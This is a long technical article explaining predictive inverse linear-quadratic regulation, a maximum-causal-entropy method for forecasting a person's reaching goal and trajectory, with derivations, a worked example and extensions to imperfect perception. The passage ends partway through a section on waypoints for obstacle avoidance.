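# Predictive inverse linear-quadratic regulation: Brian Ziebart's method for forecasting human movement and intent

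## Predicting a person's goal from an unfinished movement

Predictive inverse linear-quadratic regulation is a statistical method for predicting the goal of a person's movement before the movement ends. In a typical case, a person reaches toward a table that holds a cereal box, a bowl and a cup, and a robot beside the table must predict which object the hand will reach. The robot has to act before the hand arrives if it is to help or get out of the way, but if it acts too early, it may grab the object the person wants. It therefore needs a probability for each object, updated as the hand moves. Monfort, Liu and Ziebart developed the method for this setting in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (2015) and tested it on recordings from depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view.

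The method learns a cost function for each activity, such as reaching, pouring or placing, from recorded movements labelled with their endpoints and activities. A cost function is a formula that penalises some ways of moving more than others. To make a prediction, the method uses the part of a new movement seen so far, a list of candidate goals and a starting probability for each goal. It then calculates a probability for every combination of goal, activity and total duration, and forecasts the rest of the path. It includes duration because the calculation requires it, and because if a robot's estimate of when one activity ends is wrong, its estimate of where the next begins will be wrong too.

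Much simpler rules have been tested on computer cursors. In *Probabilistic Intentionality Prediction for Target Selection Based on Partial Cursor Tracks*, Ahmad, Langdon and colleagues (2014) tried several on the mouse movements of two people, one able-bodied and one with a severe motor impairment. Choosing the button nearest to the cursor was right 53.1% of the time for the first person and 15.3% for the second. Choosing the button that best fitted the cursor's direction of travel was right 31.2% and 4.3% of the time. Two people are a small sample, but the reasons for failure are geometrical and would also apply to a hand moving over a table. Several objects can lie in the same direction, and close to the target the bearing can swing to almost any angle.

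### Movement as a control problem

Monfort and colleagues describe movement in terms from control theory. The *state* is what the model tracks about the hand at one moment, here its position, velocity and acceleration along three axes. An *action* is what the person does to change the state over the next short step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *cost function* assigns a penalty to states and actions, and a person who moves well keeps the total low.

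Ordinary optimal control finds the best policy for a given cost function, whereas *inverse optimal control* starts from observed behaviour and infers the cost function that would make it close to optimal. Machine-learning researchers also call this inverse reinforcement learning. The idea goes at least as far back as 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked under what conditions a linear control system is optimal for some cost.

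"Linear-quadratic" refers to two simplifying assumptions. The dynamics are linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus random noise. The cost is quadratic, meaning that it consists of squares and products of the same quantities, so doubling an error quadruples its penalty. Fischer, Fleig and colleagues (2020) give an example without the noise in *An Optimal Control Model of Mouse Pointing Using the LQR*. They treat a mouse pointer as a mass on a spring with friction and update its position and velocity every two milliseconds. Their simulated user's cost combines the squared distance between pointer and target with squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a single weight sets how much the jerk matters.

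These assumptions make the best action easy to find, since at each step it equals a precomputed matrix multiplied by the state and the previous action. They also distort the task slightly, because a real button has a width and there should be no penalty anywhere inside it. No quadratic function is flat over an interval and steep outside it, so the simulated user is still penalized for small distances from the centre that a real user could ignore.

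### From many cost functions to one prediction

Behaviour alone does not determine a unique cost function. A function that assigns zero cost to everything makes every movement optimal, including the recorded ones, and many less trivial functions fit equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) aimed to resolve this ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using taxi drivers as their test case.

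Ziebart's method builds on a 2004 proposal by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng to look for a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's average statistics, such as a driver's miles of motorway and number of left turns per trip. If the driver's true cost is a weighted sum of these quantities, any policy with the same averages has the same expected cost, whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore do as well as the driver without knowing the weights.

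However, the averages are not enough for prediction. A driver who averages six motorway miles per trip may drive six miles every time, or twelve miles on half of the trips and none on the others. These two patterns lead to different forecasts for tomorrow.

Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957, to choose among the probability distributions that match the demonstrated averages. The principle is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, because any other would favor some routes without a basis in the averages. On a road network, where the outcome of each turn is certain, routes of equal cost get equal probability, and each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

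An example from the same paper shows why it matters that the model assigns probabilities to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One separates from the other two at the first junction, and those two separate later. A model that divides probability evenly at each junction gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each, but gives different probabilities for the return trip. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

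The principle determines the forecast without identifying the person's motives. Two drivers who act for different reasons but have identical statistics get the same prediction. This is enough for a robot that only has to stay out of the way, but it is a reason not to read the learned cost function as a description of what someone wants.

The method infers the goal using *Bayes' rule*. The learned cost function yields one policy for each candidate goal, and each policy assigns a probability to the movement seen so far. The method multiplies that probability by the goal's starting probability, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives the goal posterior, the probability of each goal given the partial movement. Suppose the cup and the bowl start out equally probable, and the hand's path so far is three times as probable for someone reaching for the cup. The cup then has a probability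 of 75% and the bowl 25%. If the bowl had started out three times as probable as the cup, the two would now be equally probable.

The calculation applies Bayes' rule exactly, but to estimated probabilities. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, point out that the results can be error-prone when the movement model is learned from limited data. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements probable, and a model can achieve this while still ranking the goals badly.

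### From taxi routes to cursors

The 2008 study used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. Ziebart and colleagues represented the road network as over 300,000 segments with 900,000 possible transitions between them. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

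Given a trip's start and end, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.38% for the fastest route and 77.74% for the best rival method of inverse optimal control. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, and the maximum entropy step added about one percentage point. The larger benefit of that step was a probability for every route, which Bayes' rule requires to infer an unknown destination from the first part of a trip. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the approach to people on foot, so that a robot could plan paths that disturb them less.

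Road navigation is an easy test because a turn reliably leads where the map shows. In most physical tasks, chance partly determines the result of an action, and the 2008 model handled this only by assuming that such randomness had little effect on behaviour. A related flaw of standard conditional models is that they treat the whole sequence of states as available from the start, so a gust of wind in the tenth second could help to explain a steering movement in the fifth.

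In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey removed the flaw by letting each action depend only on the states and actions that precede it. Their *maximum causal entropy* policy is the most random one that matches the demonstrations' statistics under that restriction. For quadratic costs, those statistics are the average squares and products of the state and action variables.

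They also proved a guarantee about *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gave it 1% scores 4.6, so lower is better. Among all forecasts that use only past information, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over every behaviour consistent with the matched statistics. The guarantee assumes that the statistics and the dynamics are right, and the loss can still be large, since uninformative statistics lead to a vague forecast.

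The same paper tested the principle on five imperfect demonstrations, simulated helicopter flights that wobbled around a hovering point. An earlier method tries to find a cost function that makes the demonstrations better than any alternative. No cost function made these flights optimal, so that method produced a poor controller. The controller from the maximum causal entropy cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations. This result matters for learning from human movement because people rarely move optimally either.

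In his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart applied the principle to drivers, pedestrians and players of multi-player games. For their learning step, Monfort and colleagues cite a later version, a 2013 journal article by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey.

The hand-movement work grew directly out of earlier research on computer cursors. Interface designers have long known how to make pointing easier, for instance by enlarging a button as the cursor approaches. These aids depend on knowing which button the user wants, and simple guesses are often wrong when many buttons are close together. In *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012) treated past cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem and learned a probabilistic model of them. They found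 that the model predicted intended targets more accurately.

Fischer, Fleig and colleagues (2021) write in *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* that the 2012 study fitted a generic cost function with 36 parameters and made no particular assumptions about its structure. They had used three parameters in their own 2020 model, partly to reduce the risk of overfitting (learning accidents of the training data) and partly to understand the cost function itself. They granted that the generic version suited its purpose of prediction.

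Ahmad and colleagues objected that the 2012 method needs a lot of computation and training and tightly constrains how the cursor can move. They preferred a model in which the cursor drifts toward its target. After tuning, its predictions were right 61.8% of the time for their able-bodied user. They did not run the 2012 method on the same data, so their figures don't show whether their model is less accurate.

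### Why a grid fails in three dimensions

Computation is a more serious problem for predicting hand movements than cursor movements. The usual way to calculate a policy is to divide space into cells and work out the cost of reaching the goal from each one. With 20 cells per axis, a flat surface has 400 cells and a three-dimensional space has 8,000. If the state also includes velocity and acceleration along each of three axes, it has nine components, and the same resolution requires 512 billion cells. Gaurav and Ziebart note that the running time grows with the product of the numbers of states, actions, goals and time steps.

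In 2012, Kris Kitani, Ziebart and two co-authors forecast people's activities from video by dividing the scene into cells. Monfort and colleagues judged that approach impractical at any useful resolution in three or more dimensions. *Assistive Teleoperation*, a paper on robots that help a remote operator steer them, also describes the cell-by-cell calculation as manageable for pedestrians on a floor but intractable for the many joints of a robot arm. It proposes the same solution, a quadratic approximation of the user's cost.

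With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, a few matrices describe the cost of reaching the goal from every point in space. The computer updates those matrices once per time step, without dividing space into cells. Monfort and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have non-linear dynamics or non-quadratic costs, but they justify the simplification because a robot working beside a person needs the speed.

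### Authors and funding

Mathew Monfort, Anqi Liu and Brian Ziebart, all then at the University of Illinois at Chicago, developed the 2015 method and wrote the paper on hand movements, which appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. Monfort was a doctoral student at the time, and *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control* (Monfort, 2017) names Ziebart as his thesis advisor. The companion paper, *Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems* (Chen and Ziebart, 2015), extended the approach to people who perceive the state only imperfectly. It appeared at the AISTATS statistics and machine-learning conference in San Diego in May 2015.

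Monfort and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Gaurav and Ziebart reused Monfort's code for their 2019 paper, in which they acknowledge another NSF grant and one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

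## How the forecast is computed in closed form

In the model of Monfort and colleagues, the state consists of ten numbers: the nine for the hand's position, velocity and acceleration, plus a constant 1. The action is the velocity that carries the hand to its next position. Schultz, Gaurav and colleagues, in *Goal-Predictive Robotic Teleoperation from Noisy Sensors*, apply the same model to the tip of a robot arm and write the action out as a vector of three velocities. The next state s′ follows from the present state s and the action a:

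s′ = A s + B a + noise

A and B are fixed matrices, and the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. With time measured in steps, the new position is the old position plus the action, the new velocity is the action, and the new acceleration is the action minus the old velocity. These updates use only addition and subtraction, so the dynamics are linear.

The constant 1 gives the cost function its linear terms. Without them, the cost would contain only squares and products of velocities, and would be lowest when the hand is still. But someone lifting a cup to drink moves upward at some typical speed, say 3 units per step. A penalty for departing from that speed is (v − 3)² = v² − 6v + 9, where −6v is −6 times the product of the velocity and the constant 1.

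### The two cost matrices

Placing the action above the state gives a column of 13 numbers, written [a; s]. The cost has a running part, which applies at every step before the last, and a final part, which applies at the last step T:

running cost = [a; s]ᵀ M [a; s]

final cost = (s_T − s_G)ᵀ M_f (s_T − s_G)

The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, s_T is the last state, and s_G is the goal state. M is a 13-by-13 table of weights, one for each product of two of the 13 numbers. The 2012 cursor model by Ziebart and colleagues used only M. Monfort and colleagues added M_f because the goal positions in their recordings varied widely.

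Monfort and colleagues also set many of the weights to zero. M has no weights on position, and M_f has none on velocity or acceleration. M therefore describes how the hand moves, and M_f describes how closely it must end at the goal. If the table is shifted half a metre to the left, the hand and the goal move together and the cost stays the same, so recordings made in one place remain useful in another. They expect the zeros to help across different orientations as well. This is only partly true, because the velocities are measured along fixed axes, and rotating the whole scene changes the cost unless M weights those axes alike.

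Because of the zeros in the matrices, the running cost ignores position and cannot steer the hand around a jug, so a later version adds waypoints. The zeros also mean that the final cost does not penalize arriving at full speed. Each activity has its own pair of matrices, with at most 55 distinct weights in M and six in the position block of M_f.

### From matched averages to a recursion

The method picks the policy with the highest causal entropy, which is the expected sum of −log π(a | s) over the movement, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The policy must also match the recordings on two sets of averages, called *second moments*. The first set contains the average products of every pair of entries in [a; s], summed over the steps before the last. The second contains the average products of every pair of entries in s_T − s_G at the end. Any quadratic cost is a weighted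 sum of these products, so a policy that matches their averages has the same expected cost as the demonstrator, as Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2010.

The standard way to maximise something under constraints is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each mismatch. The weights in M and M_f are these prices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works through the differentiation. Changing the probability of one action affects the entropy of that choice and also the entropy of every later choice. At the maximum, the log-probability of an action equals a constant, minus the expected cost from that step onward, plus the expected entropy of the later choices. A backward recursion computes all of this:

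Q(s, a) = running cost + expected V(s′)

V(s) = −log ∫ exp(−Q(s, a)) da

π(a | s) = exp(V(s) − Q(s, a))

At the last step, V is the final cost. At each earlier step, Q is the cost of an action plus the expected V at the next step, and V is a softened minimum of Q over all actions. Replacing the softened minimum with an ordinary one turns the recursion into the Bellman equation, the standard rule for finding an optimal policy.

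The 2015 paper by Monfort and colleagues prints a plus sign in the exponent, so what it calls a cost behaves as a reward. If cost is a penalty, the exponent needs a minus sign, as in Gaurav and Ziebart. With the plus sign, the integral over actions is finite only if the part of Q that is quadratic in the action is negative definite (below zero for every nonzero action), so putting positive penalties into the printed formulas gives an infinite integral. When costs are penalties and the sign is corrected, that part must be positive definite. Some time indices in the paper's printed list of updates are also off by one, as the derivation in its appendix shows.

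The recursion has an exact solution because V stays quadratic. Suppose that one step later it has the form

V(s′) = s′ᵀ D′ s′ + s′ᵀ h′ + constant

This is true at the last step, where D′ is M_f and h′ is −2 M_f s_G. Substituting the linear dynamics for s′ gives a Q that is quadratic in the action and the state together. The noise adds only a constant, so it has no influence on the choice of action. The quadratic part of Q has these blocks:

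C_aa = M_aa + Bᵀ D′ B

C_as = M_as + Bᵀ D′ A

C_ss = M_ss + Aᵀ D′ A

For a fixed state, exp(−Q) is the exponential of a downward-curving quadratic in the action, which is a Gaussian curve, and its integral has a textbook formula. The policy is therefore Gaussian, with a mean that is linear in the state (plus an offset that depends on the goal):

mean action = −C_aa⁻¹ (C_as s + ½ Bᵀ h′)

covariance = ½ C_aa⁻¹

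The integral also gives V one step earlier. It is quadratic again, with

D = C_ss − C_asᵀ C_aa⁻¹ C_as

h = Aᵀ h′ − C_asᵀ C_aa⁻¹ Bᵀ h′

and the calculation repeats until it reaches the start of the movement.

The mean action is exactly what an ordinary linear-quadratic controller would do, even though the policy also rewards later randomness. This is because the covariance is the same wherever the hand is, so every action leaves the same amount of entropy for later, and the entropy term cannot favour one action over another. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves the corresponding result for tasks that have no deadline and in which later costs count for less. The mean is again the ordinary controller's action, and the covariance is half the inverse of the action block, multiplied by a randomness setting. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control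 for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) uses the same Gaussian form. For non-linear tasks, it approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around a reference path, solves the approximate problem, and repeats with the new path until the solution converges.

The number of matrix updates is proportional to the number of steps T in the movement (O(T)), and the only matrix to invert is three by three. Monfort and colleagues note that sequences with the same duration and goal can share one set of updates. The D matrices can be shared more widely, because the goal appears only in h and D depends only on how many steps remain. For each activity, one backward pass over the longest duration gives the D matrices for every goal and every shorter duration.

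### Fitting the matrices

Training fits M and M_f to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. The slope of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) with respect to each weight is the predicted second moment minus the observed one. If the model predicts faster hand movements than were recorded, the predicted squared velocity is too large, the slope is positive, and training raises the penalty on speed. Training stops when the predicted and observed second moments match, which is the constraint from which the derivation began.

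A forward pass from the known starting state computes the predicted moments. At each step, the policy converts the mean and covariance of the state into a mean and covariance for the action, and the dynamics combine the state and action to give the mean and covariance of the next state. The distributions all stay Gaussian, and the average of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. Running the same pass from the hand's latest position forecasts the rest of its path for a given goal.

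The negative log-likelihood is a convex function of the weights, which is what minimisation needs, although Monfort and colleagues write that the likelihood itself is convex. The reason is easiest to see without noise. The log-likelihood of a recorded movement is then the sum of V − Q along it, and the intermediate values cancel, leaving V at the first state minus the total cost of the movement. The total cost is linear in the weights. V at the first state is concave, because it is a softened minimum, over all possible movements, of costs that are linear in the weights. The log-likelihood is therefore concave and its negative convex, so any local minimum that gradient descent finds is also a global minimum, although more than one set of weights may attain it.

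Some activities had few recordings, so Monfort and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to reduce overfitting. Each predicted moment may now differ from the observed one by up to the strength of the penalty.

### Goal, activity and duration

The policy depends on the goal G, the activity I and the total duration T. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(G, I, T | movement so far) ∝ P(G, I, T) × the product of π(a | s, G, I, T) over the steps seen

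The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A hand that reaches for a cup does not stop at the cup's centre, so Monfort and colleagues draw candidate endpoints from the spread of hand positions around target objects in the training data. They also rule out activities that do not fit what the hand is holding, such as placing an object when the hand is empty.

The starting probabilities are the product of the distance prior, exp(−α × distance), and how often the activity followed the previous two activities in the training data. The strength of the distance prior, α, is adjustable. There is no movement toward the next target to observe yet, so the forecast multiplies the posterior for the current target by the starting probabilities for the next one.

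The distance prior depends on the hand's latest position, so it is not strictly a prior. That position is the sum of the steps taken, and the likelihood already accounts for those steps. Schultz and colleagues apply the same formula at the current state.

In principle the posterior covers every possible duration. In practice, Monfort and colleagues compute a single value for each pair of target and activity:

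T = t + remaining distance / average step length

Here t is the number of steps so far, and the average step length comes from the training recordings of that activity. The rule is quick to compute, but it gives too few steps when the path is curved, because it uses the straight-line distance, and when a hand slows down near its target, as hands often do.

### A worked example

As an example, a hand moves along a line, with position s in centimetres, and has three steps left. Each action a changes the position to s′ = s + a, without noise. The running cost is 0.5a² per step, and the final cost is (s − g)², where g is the goal.

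With one step left, Q = 0.5a² + (s + a − g)². The coefficient of a² is 1.5, so the variance of the step is 1/(2 × 1.5) = 0.333, and Q is lowest at a = (g − s)/1.5. Putting that action back in gives V = (g − s)²/3 plus a constant. Using this V as the final cost for the step before, and repeating, gives:

| Steps left | C_aa | Mean step | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (g − s)/1.5 | 0.333 |
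| 2 | 0.833 | (g − s)/2.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | (g − s)/3.5 | 0.714 |

With k steps left, the mean step from position s toward goal g is (g − s)/(k + 0.5). The 0.5 appears because the penalty for missing the goal is finite. A hand at 0 with three steps left and a goal at 14 moves 4 per step on average, so its mean final position is 12. A larger penalty would bring that position closer to 14. Early steps vary more than late ones because later steps can still correct them.

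Now let there be two possible goals, at 7 and 14 cm, with equal starting probabilities. They predict first steps of 2 and 4, both with variance 0.714. The hand moves 3.5. That is 1.5 from one prediction and 0.5 from the other, so the log-odds for the far goal (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the near goal) are

(1.5² − 0.5²) / (2 × 0.714) = 1.4

and the far goal has a probability of 80%.

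A distance prior of exp(−0.2 × distance), taken at the new position, cancels this exactly. The goals are now 3.5 and 10.5 cm away, so the prior adds 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 to the log-odds of the near goal, which brings the odds back to even. This advantage stays the same as the hand advances toward the near goal, because every centimetre shortens both distances equally.

With the hand at 3.5 cm and two steps left, the predicted next step is 1.4 cm for the near goal and 4.2 cm for the far goal, each with variance 0.6 cm². The forecast for the far goal passes through 7.7 cm and ends at 11.9 cm. Its standard deviation narrows from 0.77 cm at the first point to 0.63 cm at the second. If the hand then moves 4 cm, this step adds 5.6 to the log-odds already accumulated for the far goal. The hand is now at 7.5 cm, just past the near goal, and the distance prior subtracts only 1.2. The total log-odds are 5.8,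 which gives the far goal a probability of 99.7%.

The example gives both goals the same deadline, but the duration rule would give the far goal a later one. Suppose the average step in the recordings is 3.5 cm. After the first step, the rule allows one more step for the near goal and three more for the far one, so the total durations are two and four steps. The predicted first steps become 2.8 and 3.1, with variances of 0.6 and 0.778. The observed step of 3.5 now gives log-odds of only 0.18 for the far goal, or a probability of 55%, which the distance prior lowers to 23%. Most of the earlier evidence came from the shared deadline, which made a fast start more likely for a distant goal. When the deadline grows with distance, speed is much less informative. On a table, the direction of the hand would help, but these two goals lie in the same direction.

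### What the learned matrices mean

M and M_f are weights that make the predicted second moments equal the recorded ones. Matching these moments does not necessarily recover the person's motives.

In the maximum causal entropy policy, the overall scale of the costs sets how random the movement is, so the scale can be estimated from the variability of the recordings. This is not possible with a perfect controller in ordinary control. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) points out that multiplying all cost matrices by the same positive number leaves the optimal controller unchanged, so the scale cannot be inferred from its behaviour. The scale also determines how confident the forecasts are. In the example, doubling both costs leaves the predicted first steps at 2 and 4 but halves their variance, which raises the log-odds after the first step from 1.4 to 2.8 and the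 far goal's probability from 80% to 94%.

Other ambiguities depend on which parts of the cost are free to vary. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) fixes the penalty on actions and proves, under technical assumptions, that two different state costs cannot produce the same behaviour at every step. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shows that letting the final cost vary independently of the running cost enlarges the set of costs that fit the same behaviour. For controllers that make a new plan at every step, *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) reduces the question of whether only one objective fits to a system of polynomial equations. If the system has finitely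 many solutions, a computer can list them and check whether there is only one; otherwise, a continuum of objectives fits equally well.

M_f varies independently of M, although the zeros in both matrices rule out many trade-offs between them. Individual weights within M are hard to interpret because the action at one step is the velocity at the next. Moving weight from squared velocity to squared action therefore changes the total cost only through the hand's speed at the start and end. If a movement starts and stops nearly at rest, the recordings provide little basis for distinguishing the two weights.

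Even if the fitted M and M_f were unique, they would only summarise second moments. For a given goal and duration, the forecast is always a single bell curve. If a person passes a jug on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the mean path can run through the jug, and no choice of M and M_f will produce two separate routes.

The fitted weights also reflect errors unrelated to preference. A noisier camera scatters the recorded endpoints more widely around the cup, so fitting yields a smaller M_f, as if the person cared less about reaching the cup. A person who misjudges where the cup is would produce the same pattern in the data.

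## Extensions to imperfect perception and to obstacles

The 2015 model of hand movements assumes that people know exactly where the hand is and how far it is from the goal. Someone reaching for a cup at the edge of vision does not know this, so the hand drifts until the person looks again and corrects it. A model that ignores perceptual error must treat this detour as randomness or as a preference. Chen and Ziebart dropped the assumption by using linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the dynamics stay linear and the cost quadratic but the person sees the state only through noisy measurements.

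Other researchers had already extended predictive inverse optimal control to partly hidden states, but Chen and Ziebart note that the complexity of the inference limited the use of this extension. When the state is partly hidden, the person has only a *belief* about it, a probability distribution over possible states, and a policy must specify an action for every belief the person might hold. In the LQG case every belief is Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance describe it completely.

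### Acting on a belief

At each step the person receives a measurement z of the true state s:

z = H s + measurement noise

The matrix H selects what the senses register, and R is the covariance of the noise. A driver, for example, may see the car's position in the lane without directly sensing its sideways speed. The person combines each measurement with a prediction from the previous belief, using a standard procedure called the Kalman filter. If b is the mean of the belief, P its covariance and W the covariance of the noise in the dynamics, the update is:

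b̂ = A b + B a, P̂ = A P Aᵀ + W

K = P̂ Hᵀ (H P̂ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

b′ = b̂ + K (z − H b̂), P′ = P̂ − K H P̂

The first line predicts the next state. The gain K then determines how far the measurement moves the estimate. If a person expects the hand to be at 0 cm with a variance of 4, and sees it at 3 cm with the same variance, the gain is 0.5. The new estimate is 1.5 cm, with a variance of 2.

Neither the action nor the measurement appears in the update of P, so the person cannot gain certainty by moving differently. The expected cost of a step equals the cost at b plus a term that depends only on P, and that term has no influence on the choice of action. The backward recursion therefore produces the same matrices as before, and the policy keeps the same covariance. Its mean only replaces the true state with the estimate:

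mean action = −C_aa⁻¹ (C_as b + ½ Bᵀ h′)

An optimal LQG controller also estimates the state and then acts as if the estimate were exact, and its action is the mean of this policy. Chen and Ziebart establish "close connections" of this kind between the optimal control laws and their method's predictions. They tested the method on synthetic and real data and found that it helped estimate policies shaped by partial observation. *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modelling Human Attention Switching* (2016) applied the same closed form to people who divide their attention between two tasks.

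In the earlier worked example, perceptual error changes the mean step toward a goal g, with k steps left, from (g − s)/(k + 0.5) to (g − b)/(k + 0.5), because the person acts on an estimate b of the hand's position instead of its true position s. An observer who knows s but not b has to allow for a range of estimates. If these scatter around the true position with a variance of 2, the variance of the next step rises from 0.71 to 0.88 with three steps left, but from 0.33 to 1.22 with one step left. Misperception matters most at the end, when the policy is otherwise most precise. A forecaster that ignores it will be overconfident just before the hand arrives, unless training has lowered the learned costs to compensate, in which case its forecasts of the early steps will be too random.

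### Drivers who look away from the road

LQG control assumes a fixed sensor model, but people choose where to look. In *I See What You See*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2017) gave each direction of gaze its own measurement noise and estimated that noise from behaviour. P then depends on where the person looks, and the term that did not affect actions now affects gaze. A driver who keeps reading a screen becomes less sure of the car's position, and the expected cost of that uncertainty eventually outweighs the value of reading on.

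Exact calculation becomes computationally demanding because the number of possible gaze sequences grows exponentially with time. Schmitt and colleagues assumed that one look at the road restores the belief the driver would have had without looking away. The model then only has to track the current glance away from the road, which they capped at 7.5 seconds.

The data came from 17 drivers with safety training, who were recorded on a public motorway at 80, 90 and 110 km/h. Cruise control managed speed and distance, so the drivers only had to stay in lane. In some runs they also typed 30 random digits shown on one of three displays. Each of five random splits used half of the four hours of data for testing.

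For glance durations, Schmitt and colleagues measured the divergence between the predicted and observed distributions, where zero is a perfect match. It was 0.64 for a regression that predicted actions directly, 0.55 for a maximum causal entropy model that used a best guess at the driver's perception, and 0.25 when they inferred the perception and the costs together. For the car's motion, they used log-loss, which can be negative for continuous quantities and is still better when lower. It was −7.00 for the regression and −8.58 for both other models. Inferring perception improved forecasts of where drivers looked but not of how the car moved. One explanation they offer is that drivers also react to traffic in the next lane, which the model leaves out.

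Schmitt and colleagues could not estimate the perceptual noise for a driver watching the road, because the optimisation had no finite solution. A small steering error can come from a random choice or from an accurate response to a slightly wrong perception, and the recordings fit both explanations. The researchers therefore assumed a value for this noise. They could estimate the noise for the displays because the driver's uncertainty changes during a glance away from the road, while the randomness of the steering policy does not depend on gaze. A person who watches the table throughout a reach provides much less of this contrast.

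### Hidden actions and non-linear movement

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, by Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), raises broader objections. Most inverse methods require data on the person's actions, but the body's control signals are muscle activations or neural activity, and researchers usually record only the resulting movement. Maximum causal entropy methods represent variability as a random policy, although much of it comes from noise in the senses and muscles. Many systems are also non-linear. For instance, the position of a hand is a non-linear function of the shoulder and elbow angles.

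Straub and colleagues acknowledge that Chen and Ziebart's method handles partial observation, but they say it can estimate only costs that depend on the state, which would exclude a cost for effort. Schmitt and colleagues had inferred perceptual noise within the maximum causal entropy framework, although with recorded steering actions and linear dynamics, so Straub and colleagues go too far when they write that earlier methods of this kind cannot infer noise.

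The objection about hidden actions is weaker for the model of hand movements. Monfort, Liu and Ziebart defined the action as the hand's velocity, which a computer can calculate from recorded positions. Their learned costs therefore describe speeds rather than muscular effort. This is a drawback for neuroscience, but it may not matter for a robot that only needs a forecast.

Straub and colleagues avoid the need for recorded actions by treating the true state and the person's estimate of it as one system, in which each new pair depends only on the previous pair and on noise. The researcher sees the state but not the estimate, and so keeps a probability distribution over possible estimates. At each step, the method predicts the next state and estimate, scores the recorded state against the prediction, and uses that state to update the distribution. The product of the scores is the likelihood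 of a given set of costs and noise levels, and training searches for the set that maximises it.

For non-linear systems this calculation has no exact solution, so Straub and colleagues use linear approximations of the dynamics, the policy and the person's filter around the recorded path. Planning a new movement would require repeated approximations, but because the path is already known, they need only one backward pass to compute the controller and one forward pass to compute the filter. They estimate the missing actions by least squares, but use these estimates only to choose the points around which to approximate.

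The approximation has several limitations. All beliefs must be roughly Gaussian, so the method would probably fail for a person who thinks the cup is in one of two places. The researcher must supply formulas for the dynamics and the noise. Fitting M and M_f was a convex problem, but this fit is not, and with many parameters it can stop at a local optimum or leave several sets of values that fit equally well. Straub and colleagues fitted only four parameters in their main tests: a cost for control, a cost for speed at the end, the motor noise and the observation noise.

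In each of four tasks, they drew 100 sets of parameters, simulated 50 movements per set and tried to recover the parameters. The baseline, a maximum causal entropy method with no model of perception, received the estimated actions. The table gives the median relative error, where 0.11 means an estimate was off by 11%.

| Task | With a model of perception | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
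| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The comparison favours the new method because the simulated agents perceived and acted as the method assumes, which real people may not. The reported errors also include errors in the noise parameters, which the baseline was not designed to estimate. Chen and Ziebart's method, which does model perception, was not used as the baseline.

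In another of their simulations, an agent crosses a room that has a light on one side, and its measurements of its own position become noisier with distance from the light. It first moves toward the light to find out where it is and then heads for the target. From 100 simulated movements, Straub and colleagues' method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision, whereas the baseline attributed it to a preference for that side of the room. Both methods, however, found the right target. A model can therefore be wrong about the reason for a detour and still identify the destination, at least when it has many complete movements to learn from.

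### Steering around obstacles with waypoints

The cost function cannot represent obstacles. M puts no weight on position, and even if it did, a quadratic cost could not penalize only the area around an obstacle. A quadratic that falls with distance from a jug keeps falling, so the best path would move away from the jug indefinitely.

Monfort's later version divides the work. A planner that searches a network of discrete points chooses a rough route, and the linear-quadratic model turns it into smooth motion. The route supplies *waypoints*, intermediate positions that the movement should pass near at particular steps. Each one adds a penalty to the cost at its step:

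waypoint cost = (s_t − s_w)ᵀ M_w (s_t − s_w)

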